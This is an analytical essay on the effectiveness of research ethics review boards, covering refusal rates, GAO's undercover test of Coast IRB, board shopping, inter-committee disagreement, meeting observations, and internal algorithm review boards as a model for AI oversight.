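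The Taiwanese data are more useful for judging independence. The board failed to approve 31% of proposals from the hospital's own researchers but only 12% of those from outsiders. Leniency towards colleagues would tend to produce the opposite pattern. But Tzeng and colleagues suggest that the hospital's junior researchers may have been less familiar with the requirements, so the comparison does not rule out favouritism.

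### Most of the work is asking for changes

Boards that almost never refuse a study still often ask for changes. French committees asked for changes to 69% of the protocols they approved, and the Austrian board passed only 10 of 450 applications outright at first evaluation. At Mahidol, researchers revised 89% of clinical and 82% of non-clinical studies at least once. In England, committees gave 70% of studies other than drug trials a provisional opinion at first review, meaning the committees needed changes or more information before deciding.

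Decullier and colleagues reported that a French protocol took an average of about 12 hours of expert time and about as much administrative time. The committees' own members and staff supplied the estimate, but it counts against the simplest version of the rubber-stamp charge, that nobody reads the applications.

The importance of the changes is harder to judge. In France, the most common reasons for a major revision were the information given to patients (28% of the points raised) and the arrangements for consent (18%). The Israeli board asked for 54 changes to consent arrangements, 40 of which required only a standard sentence, such as a statement that refusing to take part would not affect a soldier's service. Other changes had more effect. The board moved two studies from basic trainees to the general military population, and for some studies involving a drug or device it limited recruitment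 of conscripts to those in their final year of service.

A standard sentence can matter to a conscript who is afraid to refuse, but a count of revisions gives it the same weight as a change in who bears the risk. Most of the recorded changes concern how researchers will carry out a study. So while a high modification rate is good evidence that a board works on its applications, it is weak evidence that the board examines their purpose.

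The table sets the main records side by side. The refusal figures are final decisions where the source gives them.

| Reviewers | Period | Applications | Refused | Changes requested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz public health board | 2018–2022 | 138 | 0 | 45% at first review | Kudaibergenova and Jain |
| 25 French committees | 1994 | 1,143 | 16 (1.4%) | 69% of those approved | Decullier and colleagues |
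| Austrian university board | 2018–2023 | 450 | 7 (1.6%) | 94% at first review | Schober and colleagues |
| Mahidol University, Thailand | 2010–2013 | 278 | 2% clinical, 1% non-clinical | 89% clinical, 82% non-clinical | Adams and colleagues |
| English committees, drug trials | 2023–2024 | 608 | 27 (4%) | Not comparable, since every trial first gets a provisional opinion | Health Research Authority |
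| Israeli military board | 2013–2015 | 329 | 19 (5.8%) | 44% of those approved | Hassidim and colleagues |

### One refusal in seven years of EU grants

The largest record comes from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, an EU programme that funds researchers in every field. *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) covered all the proposals submitted from 2014 to 2020 and analysed 79,067 of them in detail. De Waele worked for the EU agency that handles the proposals.

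Applicants first complete a checklist of ethics issues. Scientific reviewers then rank the proposals, and ethics experts screen only those ranked high enough to have a chance of funding. They screened 14,725 proposals. Another 27,419 declared at least one ethics issue but ranked too low for screening. Dividing the number of refusals by all the proposals would therefore make the ethics review look even more lenient than it was.

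The outcome data are incomplete for 2,359 of the screened proposals. Of the other 12,365, the experts cleared 4,089 without conditions and 8,275 with conditions, and refused one. They marked 458 projects for a further ethics check once the work was under way, but the data do not show how many of these checks took place or what the results were.

Conditions can be demanding and still come too late to stop anything. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examined the requirements experts placed on proposals they had cleared conditionally. In the programme's individual fellowships, 99.4% of the requirements fell due after the applicant had signed the grant agreement. In grants from the European Research Council, another EU funder, only 26% did. Reviewers have more power when they set a condition before the money is committed.

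The checklist includes a category for potential misuse of the results, which bears more directly than most on what people might do with the research. Applicants ticked it 259 times in seven years, or about once in every 305 proposals. It made up between 0.13% and 0.70% of the issues they declared each year. The experts raised misuse 195 times in the much smaller group of proposals they screened.

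Many projects in fields such as mathematics or history may have had nothing to declare, but the difference between applicants and experts suggests that some applicants missed the issue or preferred not to raise it. Declaring an issue did not affect a proposal's scientific score, but it required the applicant to write an ethics annex. Buljan and colleagues found that experts identified more than twice as many issues of all kinds as applicants did (18,283 against 8,002). They examined only conditionally cleared proposals, where disagreement was most likely, so the gap across all proposals was probably smaller.

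An AI impact assessment that an agency fills in itself depends on the same kind of declaration, often with no outside expert to add what the agency left out. These figures don't include the EU's border lie-detector project, whose funding came from another part of the same research budget.

### A comparison with drug approval

The FDA, Carpenter's example of a reviewer with a credible veto, refuses far more often than ethics boards do. In a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sacks and colleagues examined 302 applications for new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half on first submission and about 74% eventually.

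About a quarter of the applications failed even after the early withdrawals that Carpenter describes. Fear of a veto does not necessarily reduce the refusal rate to 1% or 2%, so deterrence alone probably doesn't explain the boards' low rates.

The comparison is limited because drug companies and researchers apply at different stages. A drug company applies after its trials have produced results, and rewriting the application cannot fix a drug that does not work. A researcher applies to an ethics board before the study begins, when almost everything in the protocol can still change. Boards could therefore refuse few applications because they get many bad ones fixed first. AI approvals could resemble either case. A developer can often retrain a model that fails an accuracy test, but changing the model may not resolve an objection to the use itself.

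### Two boards with almost the same refusal rate

A refusal rate can reveal little. Suppose, for example, that researchers at each of two institutions plan 100 projects, 10 of which are unacceptable.

Researchers at the first institution take Board A seriously, and they never submit seven of their ten unacceptable projects because they fear the review. The board fixes two of the other three and refuses the third, so no unacceptable project goes ahead. It has refused one of 93 applications, a rate of 1.1%.

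At the second institution, researchers submit all 100 projects to Board B. It refuses one of the unacceptable projects and approves the other nine without changes. Its refusal rate is 1.0%.

The number of unacceptable projects that go ahead is the number planned, minus those deterred, repaired or refused. For Board A this is 10 − 7 − 2 − 1 = 0, and for Board B it is 10 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 9. The refusal rate is the number refused divided by the number submitted. It leaves out repairs, and deterrence affects it only by slightly reducing the number of submissions. A board that refused five harmless projects and approved all 10 unacceptable ones would have a refusal rate of 5% and a worse record than either board. Coast IRB, a US commercial board, approved a study of a fictitious medical device in an undercover test, so a board like Board B is plausible.

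Modification rates would not separate the boards either. Board A improved two unacceptable projects, but Board B could have requested new wording in 80 consent forms. To tell them apart, investigators would need several kinds of data:

- Records of projects at the planning stage, from funding applications or anonymous surveys of researchers, would show what people dropped and why.
- Protocols from before and after review would show whether the changes removed serious problems, especially if the assessors did not know which version was which.
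- A second review of a random sample of approved projects, by people independent of the board, would show how many unacceptable ones got through.
- Test applications with known faults would show whether the board notices them.

Evidence on deterrence is scarce. After the Israeli military tightened its rules in 2008, the average number of proposals reaching its review process rose from 91 a year in 2002–2007 to 115 a year in 2008–2015, perhaps because researchers now had help preparing them. Stricter review could still have deterred the worst proposals. The example assumes that Board A deters only unacceptable projects, but a real board may well deter good ones too. Tzeng and colleagues cite suggestions that researchers sometimes abandon studies because of delays at the board.

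The example also assumes that everyone agrees which 10 projects are unacceptable. People can largely agree about a study that hides a serious risk from its participants, but not about contested uses of AI. A second review of approved AI systems would therefore have to state whose standard it applied. Otherwise, the two reviews might agree only because both groups of reviewers left out the same question.

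### US regulators have not measured whether boards protect people

The US government has not collected the data that would distinguish Board A from Board B. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that neither of the two federal agencies that oversee the boards had assessed how well the boards protect participants. These are the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections, part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The department's inspector general had recommended work on performance measures as early as 1998.

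The agencies inspect boards mainly to check whether they follow the regulations. There are about 2,300 boards in the United States. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, while the Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine ones a year. Such an inspection could find both boards in the example fully compliant. GAO also found that the office did not verify how many studies boards said they review, so even the denominator for a national refusal rate would be unreliable.

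Protection is hard to measure. Researchers have not validated any measure of it, and a participant's safety also depends on the investigator, the sponsor and the institution. Officials once considered a central database of adverse events (medical harms that occur during a study), which might have allowed comparisons between boards, but they dropped the idea after many commenters questioned whether the data would support general conclusions. Even a good database would have missed harms to people outside the study.

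GAO recommended that the agencies consult experts on how to measure the boards' effectiveness and adopt new methods "as appropriate". The agencies held public meetings in 2023 and 2024 and took advice from a federal advisory committee. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, while noting that the department "did not implement new approaches at this time", so regulators still had no measure of whether the boards work. GAO also recommended that the Office for Human Research Protections assess each year whether it inspects enough boards. That recommendation was still open in December 2025, when the department said staff cuts would affect progress.

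GAO's report lists four methods that experts had proposed: audits of board meetings by members of other boards, surveys of board members and researchers, surveys of participants, and mock protocols. Surveys can show whether people feel protected, but a participant may feel safe in a study with a hidden risk. Mock protocols avoid this problem because the people who write them know in advance what is wrong with them. They could show whether a board catches a known fault, but not how many bad projects researchers never submit.

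## Undercover and duplicate-application tests of review boards

GAO tested review boards undercover in 2008 and 2009 using a mock protocol, one of the methods it later listed in 2023. Other researchers have sent the same application to several boards. Such tests can show how different boards treat the same project, which ordinary decision records rarely do.

### An invented device before three commercial boards

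GAO's investigators made up a company, a researcher and a surgical gel called Adhesiabloc. Gregory Kutz, who ran GAO's undercover investigations, told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (2009) that the investigators had no technical expertise and put the protocol together from material on the internet. *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), the transcript of that March 2009 hearing, gives more detail. Under the protocol, someone other than the surgeon would put a litre of the gel into a woman's abdomen after an operation, to stop tissues from sticking together as they healed. The active ingredient made up 2.5% of the gel, and the protocol did not specify the rest. The gel matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices.

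GAO searched online for independent boards, meaning private boards outside the organisation whose research they review. It picked three that seemed to require less initial paperwork than others. Kutz told O'Reilly (2009, *IRB disclosure policies, review procedures found lacking*) that GAO had openly said it was "shopping for an IRB to give us a quick turnaround".

Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, approved the study by seven votes to none in the autumn of 2008, after GAO simplified the consent form to a fifth-grade reading level at the board's request. The board's minutes described the gel as "probably very safe". The protocol mentioned animal studies, but the board never asked to see them. It also accepted a forged Virginia medical licence dated 1990, although the state requires doctors to renew their licences every two years. The board's chair later told congressional staff that she had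 not read the full protocol.

GAO had falsely told Coast that the FDA had cleared the gel for sale, and the board took this as evidence that no further risk assessment was needed. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. One doctor on the board questioned the claim, but nobody followed up, and he told the other members by e-mail that a lack of FDA approval would not change his recommendation.

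The other two boards raised objections that the investigators could not answer. The first asked for the results of the animal tests, and its manager later said she had worried that the gel could cause infection. An employee of that board called the protocol "junk". The second board asked where the surgery would take place and how the researcher would record the incisions. One of its members told GAO that the board had voted unanimously to reject the study, which he called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". GAO then withdrew both applications.

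Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that the company had followed FDA regulations and fallen victim to a sophisticated fraud. The other two boards did not question the forged licence or CV either, but they objected to the study because the plan itself looked dangerous. Coast also had the excuse of a false FDA clearance, which Kutz's testimony suggests GAO gave only to Coast, but the doctor's e-mail makes it doubtful that the clearance decided the vote.

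Dueber also produced a toxicology report, completed the day before the hearing, that found no sound scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. But most of the gel's contents were unspecified, so nobody could have shown that it was safe, though GAO could not prove it was dangerous because it had not checked the other boards' medical objections.

Kutz said a real company could have begun testing the gel on patients. Joanne Less of the FDA replied that a study of such a device also needed the FDA's permission. But the FDA relied on the company to apply, and a company willing to invent an FDA clearance might not have applied.

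Coast had much of what a reviewer needs to refuse an application. It had legal authority, and five of the seven members who voted had medical backgrounds. After Congress wrote to the company in February 2009, a team of its staff found in a few hours that the applicant and the licence were fake. But speed was part of what Coast sold, and careful checks would have slowed its reviews.

### A registration that made a fake company look credible

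GAO also set up a fake review board with a dog as its president. The board advertised "Fast Approval!" and claimed to be "HHS approved", referring to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A real company asked it to approve a clinic as a new site for trials involving invasive surgery, which GAO declined to do. Five other companies inquired about its services. According to the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, a research coordinator said the low price and quick turnaround had attracted the company that sought approval. The fake board could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the trials were privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product.

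The fake board had registered with HHS through an online form. The invented device company then applied to HHS for an assurance. Institutions must make this formal commitment to follow the federal rules before they can receive federal research money. The company named the fake board as its reviewer, and HHS approved the application. The submissions included a person called April Phuls and a town called Chetesville, Arizona. The law required HHS to consider whether the board was adequate, but the three employees who handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month did not check whether the information was true.

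Jerry Menikoff, who directed the HHS office responsible, compared the register of boards to a phone book and said that neither a registration nor an assurance was an endorsement. Yet people at one of the boards that rejected the gel told GAO that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible. This resembles a legitimation effect, because an official approval raised confidence in an applicant that the officials had not examined. It is a single anecdote, but it comes from professionals who might have been expected to know that the number was not an endorsement.

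### Coast's record and its closure

Coast gave Congress records of 356 protocols it had reviewed over five years. Representative Edward Markey told the hearing that the board had approved all of them, and that only one of the 2,492 individual votes was against approval. Dueber replied that Coast had approved more studies than that and that he believed it had declined some, though he did not know how many. He added that later audits had overturned some approvals.

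Even if every protocol passed Coast's review, that record alone would not prove that Coast was careless. The undercover test adds evidence that the record lacks, because Coast approved, after minor edits, an application designed to be vague and risky.

The FDA had inspected Coast four times before the test without exposing the problem. The first three inspections found only minor deviations from the regulations, and the fourth led to a warning letter in March 2008 about Coast's misuse of its faster review procedure. According to Less, inspectors usually follow two or three studies through a board's files. Coast claimed on its website that an FDA inspector had given it a "commendation", but Less said the agency does not give commendations.

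Four days after the hearing, Coast IRB (2009) promised twelve reforms. In another warning letter, the FDA found that the board had not established that the risks of the gel study were minimal and reasonable in relation to its benefits. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under FDA rules and to halt enrolment in existing ones. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that several significant customers then left and the company decided to close, which could have affected about 300 ongoing studies. The closure shows that customers can punish a lax board once the public knows about it. Before the test, Coast had sent prospective customers a testimonial calling it the quickest board the writer had worked with.

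### Shopping for a lenient board

Two of the three boards correctly refused the project, but the company needed only one approval and could legally ignore the refusals. Trying several boards until one approves is called board shopping. Coast encouraged it by offering researchers a coupon for a free first review, worth $1,300, with the words "coast through your next study". In the small print, Coast told them they could try another board at the same time and compare.

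In 2002 the US government considered requiring applicants to disclose earlier boards' decisions, but dropped the idea in 2006. Less said the FDA had received 55 comments and found no real reason for concern. Companies also have legitimate reasons to approach several boards, such as starting a study sooner, and the FDA feared that sharing reviews between dozens of sites would overwhelm the boards. These are fair objections to a disclosure rule, but the lack of evidence of shopping is not reassuring, because a later board cannot easily learn of an earlier refusal unless the applicant mentions it.

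Applying to several boards can greatly increase a bad project's chance of approval. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of approval at any one board and the boards decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* boards approves it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five boards and 65% for ten. An applicant who knows which boards are lenient will need fewer attempts. AI developers who can choose among competing verifiers would have the same opportunity.

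GAO's test cannot show how common lenient boards were, because GAO deliberately chose boards with light paperwork. Even if it had chosen the three boards at random, one failure in three would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%. Kutz himself told Congress that he could not say whether the results were isolated cases. Dueber reasonably asked why GAO had not tested 40 or 50 boards.

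People in the industry disagreed about how typical Coast was. In *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, Katsnelson quotes Paul Goebel, a former FDA official who had also worked for an independent board. Goebel contrasted a small number of very careful boards with others that offered quick reviews and trusted what applicants told them. The medical director of another independent board denied that Coast was typical, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. The test also left out boards run by universities and hospitals, which do not compete for applicants in the same way but may be reluctant to turn down colleagues.

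### University boards that refused on political grounds

An older experiment found university boards quite willing to refuse proposals. For *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research* (1985), the psychologists Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin sent invented proposals to 157 university boards. The proposed treatment of participants was the same, but the political sensitivity of the topics differed. Some proposals were for studies of racial discrimination in hiring, for example, and others were for studies of discrimination by height or weight. Some versions also contained an ethical problem, such as deceiving participants. The boards were about twice as likely to refuse the sensitive proposals as the others, and the main reason they gave was the possible political impact of the findings.

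A board that approves everything would have treated both groups of proposals alike, so the result is evidence against the view that boards simply rubber-stamp proposals. These boards read closely enough to notice the proposals' political implications and were willing to act on them. But they appear to have used their power for a purpose other than protecting participants, since participants faced the same treatment under both groups of proposals.

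The experiment also complicates the complaint that reviewers never consider the disputed question. The boards took into account the political consequences of the findings, which the Common Rule now puts outside their scope. Reviewers may therefore act on such questions despite a formal scope limit, but without agreed standards or public debate.

This should worry critics who want AI reviewers to judge whether a use is right. A committee with that wider scope might block a harmful system, or it might block a useful one because its members dislike the politics. If the committee published its reasons and allowed appeals, as Daniels and Sabin proposed for health services, its decisions would be easier to challenge.

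A board's membership may also affect its decisions. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993) describes a survey in which psychologists judged the costs and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who gave more weight to the costs were mostly women with recent doctorates who worked in services such as counselling, while those who gave more weight to the benefits were mostly men with older doctorates who worked in research. The survey did not observe real boards, but it suggests that replacing some members could change a board's decision.

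The experiment by Ceci and his colleagues is more than forty years old and covered only social science proposals at US universities. What counts as politically sensitive has changed since then, so its numbers are a poor guide to what boards would refuse today. Its method is still useful because it varied the politics of a proposal while holding the treatment of participants constant. A similar experiment could give AI reviewers the same system, with the same error rates, under two descriptions, one as a tool for finding missing children and the other as a tool for identifying protesters.

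### The same protocol, different verdicts

Rosnow, Ceci and colleagues also report that one university often approved a proposal unchanged while another in the same city amended or refused it. The best-known test of such disagreement involves the committees that approve animal studies at US institutions, much as review boards approve studies on people. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) asked each of 50 randomly sampled committees for three animal behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed. Each of the 150 protocols then went to another committee for a second review.

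Committees could approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision or reject it. The two sets of decisions agreed no more often than expected by chance, however severe the procedures were for the animals. In most cases where one committee had disapproved a protocol, the other approved it. The journal *Animal Welfare* summarized the study in *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*.

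Two committees can agree most of the time by chance. If each approves 90% of protocols regardless of their content, both will approve 81% and both will reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. This could be mistaken for a shared standard, even though neither committee's decision helps predict the other's. Researchers therefore have to compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from the approval rates alone.

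The second committees tended to be harsher. They may have been freer to criticize because they were not judging their own colleagues, or they may have lacked background that the first committees had. According to the summary, this bias did not fully explain the disagreement. The quality of the protocols may also have contributed. Reviewers judged 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or weakly justified, and two committees may well interpret an unclear protocol differently.

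*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, by Lee Green, Julie Lowery and colleagues (2006), found more agreement among review boards about the outcome but little about how to reach it. The researchers sought approval for the same study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study, which only observed existing care, to qualify for a faster review. Ten sites gave it the faster review, 31 required a full one, one exempted it from review, and one refused it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly over the wording of the consent form.

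Nearly every site eventually allowed the study, a good result for a low-risk project. The study did not test whether the same boards would agree about a dangerous or disputed project. The single refusal shows that an unusually strict board can reject even a low-risk project.

Boards may disagree for legitimate reasons, such as different state laws, local concerns, or reasonable differences in how they weigh the same risk. They may also disagree because of carelessness, and agreement figures do not distinguish between these causes. According to the summary in *Animal Welfare*, Plous and Herzog suggested more training and a more standard review process. Rosnow and colleagues proposed a casebook of real protocols with expert analysis, and an advisory board that could examine disputed decisions. Any of these changes might make boards more consistent, but consistent boards could still all be too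 lenient or too strict.

An approval means that an authorized committee reviewed a project and allowed it, perhaps after improving it. It is easier to defend as permission than as a judgment of the project's merits. If another committee's decision would have been unrelated to the first committee's, as in the animal study, the approval gives outsiders little reason to think the project better than one that a different committee refused. Anyone who cites an approval as evidence that a project is acceptable should therefore be able to show that other competent reviewers, working independently, would probably have approved it too.

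## Observation and interviews inside review boards

Duplicate applications show that boards disagree about the same project, but not why. A few researchers have sat in on meetings or questioned members to find out how boards decide. In *Behind Closed Doors*, the sociologist Laura Stark (2011) describes three US boards that let her attend and record their meetings for a year. She also interviewed a national sample of board chairs.

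### Precedent and the character of the applicant

Members compared each protocol with cases their board had already decided, which Stark calls local precedents. They seldom worked from the general criteria in the Common Rule. In the National Academies workshop report *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, she gives this reliance on precedents as a second reason boards disagree, alongside unequal staff and training. In her own research, 18 boards considered a hypothetical proposal to study whether companies screen ex-convicts by race. Inside Higher Ed, which interviewed her about the book, reports that the boards responded very differently.

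Precedent gives applicants some protection against arbitrary treatment, because a board that allowed a method last year will probably allow it again. It works less well for new kinds of research. Stark warns that boards may compare these studies with the wrong case, and she advises researchers to cite similar studies in their applications. This is sensible, but it also lets applicants influence which comparison the board makes.

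Boards judged the applicant as well as the study. Members treated spelling mistakes as a sign that a researcher might also get a dose wrong or leave too much to students. Stark's *Victims in Our Own Minds?* (2007) describes a meeting where a psychologist persuaded the board to let an investigator stretch the recruitment rules, partly because "she's very conscientious". The chair accepted that the board might have to apologise to the government if something went wrong. A board cannot supervise a study day to day, so it has good reason to care who will run it. But members know their colleagues better than they know strangers, and an application without spelling mistakes may reflect a paid proofreader rather than a careful researcher.

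Almost all the votes Stark saw were unanimous, and the strongest dissent was an abstention. But members often arrived with disagreements and settled them in discussion. Unanimous votes are therefore weak evidence that a board approves studies without real scrutiny, even though Coast IRB's nearly unanimous record looked damning.

They are also weak evidence that everyone had a say. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied meetings at eight leading academic medical centres and found that chairs and the members assigned to a protocol contributed substantially, while the others said little. The Common Rule requires every board to include a non-scientist and an outsider, but as *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out, an attendance record does not prove that their perspectives had any influence.

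The origins of the system help explain why boards have so much discretion. In 1966 the US Surgeon General, William Stewart, told the heads of research institutions that their own "wisdom and sound professional judgment" would determine what counted as participants' rights, informed consent and risk. Stark concludes from the archives that officials mainly wanted to move responsibility away from the government, and that they cared more about proper procedure than about the content of any decision. She calls the boards "declarative groups" because declaring a practice acceptable would make it so. Later US regulations gave the boards more detailed criteria.

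### What boards discuss and what they leave out

In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) compared board discussions with seven Common Rule criteria. They recorded 20 meetings at 10 leading US academic medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009, covering 104 protocols. For each protocol, they noted which relevant criteria the application did not adequately address, then checked the transcript to see whether the board had raised them.

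The table gives the results for six of the criteria. The last column gives the share of all 104 protocols that had a gap the board did not mention either.

| Criterion | Applications with a gap | Gaps the board discussed | Gaps left open, share of all protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting vulnerable participants | 55 | 48 (87%) | 7% |
| Minimizing risk | 82 | 65 (79%) | 16% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 39 (75%) | 13% |
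| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 27 (46%) | 31% |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 39 (43%) | 50% |
| Equitable selection of participants | 52 | 21 (40%) | 30% |

Boards discussed the seventh criterion, informed consent, in 102 of the 104 reviews (98%), and asked questions or requested changes in 92. Lidz and colleagues counted consent discussions across all the protocols, including any that already handled consent well, so the 98% is not comparable with the percentages in the third column. The last column allows a fairer comparison between criteria. In half of all reviews, the application did not adequately weigh risks against benefits and the board did not mention how they compared, whereas boards failed to discuss consent in only two reviews.

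The Common Rule requires boards to weigh risks against benefits, so their frequent failure to do so came from habit, not from a formal limit on their scope. In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz says that boards often take the benefit "for granted", on the assumption that research is a good thing. He adds that it is very hard for a board to judge whether a study will teach anyone anything. Members also tended to accept the exclusion of whole groups from a study without asking why.

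The boards did, however, look beyond paperwork. They raised most of the gaps concerning risk and vulnerable participants, and *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* notes that the boards in the same study often asked for changes to the research design. Lidz called the discussions thoughtful and serious. Members may also have been silent because they had little to say about a conventional study. Some may have weighed the benefits privately before the meeting, though nobody else can check a judgment they never voiced. The recordings also cannot show whether participants in the studies with open gaps came to any harm.

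Surveys of boards can produce different results. In *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia*, 23 of 26 boards said they evaluated whether risks were reasonable in relation to benefits, but only nine said they evaluated how researchers would keep data confidential. In the American findings, boards considered confidentiality more often than the balance of risks and benefits. Saudi boards may work differently, or the respondents may have described what they thought a board should do.

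### Checklist compliance

Critics often accuse reviewers of ticking boxes, or more precisely, of checking that an application contains each required item in an acceptable form without judging whether the project should go ahead. Unlike symbolic compliance, this checklist compliance can change what researchers do. Researchers who rewrite a confusing consent form at a board's request will give participants better information, even if nobody on the board asked whether the study was worth doing.

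Consent forms are among the easier items for a board to check. The form is part of the application, so a reviewer who knows little about the field can read it, mark an unclear sentence and later confirm that the researcher has changed it. Reviewers can check privacy similarly, by asking where researchers will store the data and who will have access. One board member told the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman (2011), for *The Ethics Police?*, that the board was "pretty darn powerful" because of how many consent forms it sent back.

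Reviewers cannot settle whether a study is worth doing by checking a document. They would have to predict what the study will find and decide how much the knowledge matters. Stark argues that, despite the language of the regulations, boards cannot really weigh risks against benefits because the two have no common measure. Asking a colleague for clearer wording is also less awkward than saying that the project has little value.

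A reviewer can quickly see whether a protocol has a plan for monitoring safety data, yet the recorded boards let more than half of the gaps in this area pass. They did much better on minimizing risk, which takes more expertise to judge, so ease of checking does not explain the whole pattern. Precedent may explain some of the difference, since a board tends to look for problems it has met before.

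Boards also have a principled reason to focus on consent. Stark found in archives that government lawyers in the 1960s wanted to protect people from harm, but also to protect their right to make their own decisions, even unwise ones. If a consent form is honest and clear, participants can judge for themselves whether the study is worth the risk, so it matters less that the board doesn't address that question. This defence fails for police cameras, which scan people without their consent. If AI reviewers copied the boards' habits, they could check every document without anyone examining the value of the system.

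A checklist would probably have helped the recorded boards. Lidz suggested that the chair keep a list of the criteria and make sure the board had addressed and decided each one before moving on. Such a list would have exposed all 52 cases in which nobody compared risks with benefits. He also thought that staff, supervised by the chair, could check routine items such as privacy, leaving the board more time for risk.

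A common list would also make decisions easier to compare. An outsider could see that one board had dealt with safety monitoring and another had not, which is hard to tell when each board relies on its members' memories of past cases. Klitzman argues in Relias Media's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* that shared guidelines for interpreting the regulations would make decisions less subjective. Stark proposes shared collections of past decisions, and the University of Otago in New Zealand already hosts a public one.

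But a checklist can only make a board raise a question. In two of the recorded reviews, members discussed how to minimize risk without resolving the matter, and a chair could have ticked "discussed" both times. A useful checklist would therefore have the board record its decision and reasons.

### What board members say about power and pressure

Klitzman contacted the leaders of 60 boards, one from every fourth institution on a list of the 240 that received the most funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Leaders from 34 institutions agreed to participate. He interviewed 46 people for two hours each, including 28 chairs and co-chairs. He asked about research integrity, and the conversations repeatedly turned to conflicts with researchers.

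Many interviewees denied having much power. One administrator pointed to the rules, as Luhmann expected judges to do, saying that if a study follows the regulations, "then it's not a matter of power". Klitzman disagrees because boards interpret the same regulations differently.

One chair said her board could tell a researcher not to do a study, "but we've never done that". She saw the board's job as helping researchers find their way through the federal rules. It reviewed social science research, almost all of it low-risk, so the lack of refusals is not alarming in itself. Klitzman suggests that boards reviewing more invasive research may be more likely to block or fundamentally alter it.

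The interviews also provide some of the little evidence on whether board review deters research. One interviewee said that some researchers avoid studying vulnerable groups so that they don't have to go through review, and that as a result nobody could, for example, observe bullying in a schoolyard. This board, unlike the imaginary Board A, appears to have deterred research that could have helped children.

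Institutional pressure in these accounts is mostly about speed. Researchers complain to the institution's leaders about delays, and the leaders then press the board or send protocols to a commercial one. One chair, whose institution had recently started using a commercial board, thought the in-house board had been fairly quick. The chair blamed much of the delay on the grants and contracts office and other reviews, and saw the board as "the fall guy". The institution could weaken the board without overruling any of its decisions, by sending protocols elsewhere.

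A board's ability to resist pressure may depend on who leads it. One interviewee said that researchers gave the board less trouble because its chair also headed a department. Not every chair has that standing, even though the Common Rule gives every board the same formal authority. But senior chairs have a conflict of interest if they depend on the success of the departments whose research they judge. In *Members of the Same Club* (2011), which draws on the same interviews, Klitzman reports that members may want to help an applicant or may be competing with one, and that their colleagues or institution may gain from an approval. Members often decided for themselves whether to withdraw from a case.

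These are the views of board leaders, and Klitzman did not observe meetings, examine records or interview the researchers who complained. The interviews show how pressure reaches a board, but they cannot establish how often it changes a decision.

### Committees that review algorithms

Some organisations have set up internal committees to review algorithms. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them described a review board at their organisation. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, before many organisations had much experience of reviewing generative AI.

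Five of the eight boards could stop an algorithm. Both finance boards had this power, as did three of the four health boards. The other health board, the one government board and the one technology industry board did not. The five decided in different ways, including majority vote, unanimous vote and agreement between the co-chairs.

A board's power to refuse matters only for systems that reach it. Both finance boards and two of the health boards reviewed every algorithm. Two boards reviewed only documentation, and another reviewed a system only when its developers asked, which developers who expect trouble have little reason to do.

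The interviews do not show how often the boards refused. Nearly all the interviewees struggled to say what success would mean. Their organisations counted things like reviews, registered tools and overdue problems, and one board counted approvals and issues caught before deployment. Another tracked the outcomes of its reviews, but Hadley and colleagues give no figures. One finance interviewee pointed to the lack of public failures, but a board could also achieve that through luck or secrecy.

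Pressure to approve came up more often than any other difficulty. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described tension between responsible AI and profit. Seven said their organisations or others saw governance as losing money because it slowed development, and three said rapid deployment took priority over ethics. One said responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because the usual performance measures did not count preventing harm. But two people in finance and health care said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive. Companies in those industries were already used to regulation, and their boards were the most likely to have a veto.

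Hadley and colleagues conclude that algorithm review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. They base this on the opinions of interviewees they chose as likely to take part in responsible AI work. They recruited some of them at a conference on algorithmic fairness. These opinions are better evidence of what practitioners value than of what the boards achieve. Four interviewees warned that responsible AI can become marketing or a performance.

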